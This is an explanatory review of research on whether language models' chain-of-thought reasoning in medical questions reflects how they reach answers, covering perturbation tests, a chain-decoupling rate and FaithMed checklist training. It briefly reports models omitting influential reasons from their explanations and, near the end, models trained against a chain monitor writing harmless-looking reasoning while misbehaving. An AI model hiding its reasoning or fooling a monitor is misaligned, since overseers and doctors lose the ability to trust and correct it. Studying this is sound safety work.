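In the largest medical test so far, Xu, Gao and colleagues (*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, August 2026) gave 14 models 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. They used 30 kinds of edit and collected about 364,000 responses. Seventeen of the edits altered the chain, for example by deleting a step, and 13 altered the question, for example by changing the patient's age or turning "mild" into "severe".

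One MedMCQA question asks which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness: acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned about the acute illness and correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed only the word "acute" to "chronic". This time, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment of the acute form and chose acetazolamide again. Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops in people who live at high altitude for years, so the model's reasoning and answer still addressed the original question.

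Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens using edits that changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding or reversed its severity. For each edit, they recorded whether the new chain mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table gives the share of 10,615 edits with each outcome, for the 11 models whose chains they could read.

| | Same answer (%) | Different answer (%) |
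|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new detail | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Chain doesn't mention it | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The chain-decoupling rate is the bottom left figure, the share of edits after which the model neither mentions the new detail nor changes its answer:

$$\text{CDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{chain}_i \text{ omits the edit}\right] \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}'_i = \hat{y}_i\right]$$

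Here $N$ is the number of edits, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer before edit $i$, and $\hat{y}'_i$ is its answer afterwards. The mountain sickness example counts towards the rate because both terms are 1.

A program searched each chain for the new word, such as "chronic", or for any negation if the edit had negated a finding, and counted a match as a mention of the edit. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that only about half of the counted chains really mentioned the edit. A language model that judged the chains by meaning put the rate at 74.3%, so the result doesn't depend on the word search.

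### Whether an unchanged answer is a fault

The rate is less alarming because the edits mostly didn't change the right answers. Two clinicians reread 197 edited questions, and Xu and colleagues report that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, including questions that a clinician found ambiguous. Both clinicians judged the right answer clearly unchanged in 60.4% of cases, and they never both thought it had changed. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually reasonable, as it was for mountain sickness, where acetazolamide is still the best of the four options. Any fault must be that the chain didn't mention the edit.

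That failure is plain when a model discusses the wrong form of a disease, but most of the edits must have changed the patient's age or sex instead. Each model answered 800 questions. The negation edits fitted about 10% of them and the severity edits about 14%, and each came in two versions, which gives roughly 800 × 0.24 × 2 = 384 edits. That leaves about 581 of each model's 965 edits, or 60%, for age and sex.

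A sensible chain can leave out a patient's age if the age is irrelevant to the question. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the original chains mentioned the original age or sex. If the chains seldom did, much of the 72.9% reflects what chains usually leave out and is weak evidence about whether the model read the question. A separate rate for the severity edits would be more informative than the pooled one.

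Some edits also produced odd questions. One clinician judged 5.6% of the edited questions invalid and the other 26.9%. The word list for changing a patient's sex has no pronouns, so a question could describe a woman and then call her "he".

The rate also varies widely between models. It was 94.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Two medical models, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B, had rates of 95.9% and 88.9%, but their chains averaged about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything. Without these two models, the average is 68.5%.

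Meditron-7B, another medical model, had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but its chains were hardly better. It changed its answer without mentioning the edit in 52.5% of cases, and its accuracy of 24% suggests it was close to guessing. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had a rate of 50.9% and changed its answer without mentioning the edit in another 35.8% of cases.

Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate the rate for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had saved only those models' answer letters. The 72.9% figure therefore applies only to open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and nobody has measured the rate for the strongest models of late 2026.

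The omissions can still matter when an answer changes. The two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. If the chain doesn't mention the detail that changed the answer, a doctor who reads it gets no warning.

### Editing the chain

Xu and colleagues also found that damaging the chain barely changed accuracy. The median change across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. The researchers conclude that the chains are largely decorative, meaning that the text doesn't determine which option the model picks.

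However, these edits did only mild damage to the reasoning. After a chain was cut short, the model could continue writing and replace the missing text. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* prevented this by making the model answer directly from the shortened reasoning. The edit that introduced an error into a step changed a number by at most 7, which seldom matters in a chain about which drug or disease to choose.

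Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 15% of the time when the researchers deleted a step and 3% of the time when they inserted an irrelevant sentence, so its steps had some influence. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 14% of the time after a deletion and 16% after an insertion, which looks more like general instability.

Writing a chain also lowered accuracy by 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 12.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with direct answering, so the written text must have influenced some answers. The step-by-step prompt that Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma also changed many of its answers, although misread output accounts for some of these changes.

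### Where the chain does determine the answer

Faithfulness depends on the task. Barez and colleagues cite research in which models needed their intermediate steps to solve hard problems, so the chain was part of the computation. In medicine, this is most likely for calculations. A model that has to write 18 × 15 = 270 before it can divide by 30 is probably using the 270, but a model may not need a chain to recall where pectoralis minor originates. The tests described above used exam questions, which mostly don't require calculation.

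A chain can also influence an answer in ways that the model's later explanation omits. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting reasons into models' chains, such as a hateful reason to avoid Einstein, changed their answers accordingly. When asked to explain the change, the models left out the most extreme reasons more than 90% of the time. A doctor who asks a model to justify a diagnosis afterwards may therefore learn less than one who reads the original chain.

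Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the chain even though it left out the hint. Such a chain is incomplete, which is a smaller fault than having no connection to the answer.

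### Checking a chain that didn't determine the answer

Doctors can also benefit from a chain that played no part in the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument, and if it is sound, it supports the diagnosis however the model reached it. The expert who annotated InstructGPT's chains for Liévin and colleagues found false medical statements this way, without having to know whether they had caused the wrong answers. The mountain sickness chain is also useful because readers can see that its reasoning is about the wrong illness.

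This kind of checking covers only what the model wrote down, so it can't reveal a hint that the model followed without mentioning it, or a finding that it never considered. It also takes expertise. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

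### Training a model to use evidence

Another response is to train models to write steps that a reader can check against a source. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small Qwen3 models that could search a collection of medical texts. Clinicians helped write a 26-item checklist based on evidence-based medicine, and the researchers cut it to 15 items. The items include whether a cited passage supports the claim and whether the evidence applies to the particular patient. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each step against the relevant items.

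The training signal for step $k$ of attempt $i$ combines two comparisons:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \lambda A_{i,k}^{P}$$

$A_i^{O}$ is high if the attempt reached the right answer when other attempts at the same question did not. $A_{i,k}^{P}$ is high if the step met more of the checklist than comparable steps in other attempts. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.05, so in an attempt with $A_i^{O} = 1$, a step with $A_{i,k}^{P} = 2$ gets 1.1 and a step with −2 gets 0.9. Within a successful attempt, the model therefore learns a little more from the steps that met more of the checklist.

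The table gives average accuracy on seven medical question sets.

| Model | Search, no training (%) | Search, reward for answers only (%) | FaithMed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.6 | 41.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.5 | 56.5 | 61.2 |

On average, FaithMed gained 9 points over untrained search and 5.8 over training on answers alone. For the larger model, much of the gain came from MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 29.6% with untrained search to 56.5%, while accuracy on MedMCQA rose by less than a point. Checklist scores rose by 15.5 points on average, partly because the training rewarded the same checklist.

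In one published example, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four numb patches of skin. The untrained model chose three drugs. The trained model cited one passage that sets the threshold for the more extensive form at six patches and another that gives two drugs for the milder form. It recommended those two drugs. World Health Organization guidelines have recommended all three drugs for both forms since 2018, so the second passage is out of date, and a doctor can find the mistake because the model cited it.

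Zhang and colleagues call a chain "faithful" when the retrieved evidence supports its steps, but those steps may not have determined the answer. Rewarding the text of a chain may weaken the connection between the steps and the answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models trained to satisfy a monitor of their chains learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a model states but not why. To test whether the cited passages influenced the answers, Zhang and colleagues would have to remove or alter those passages and see whether the answers changed.
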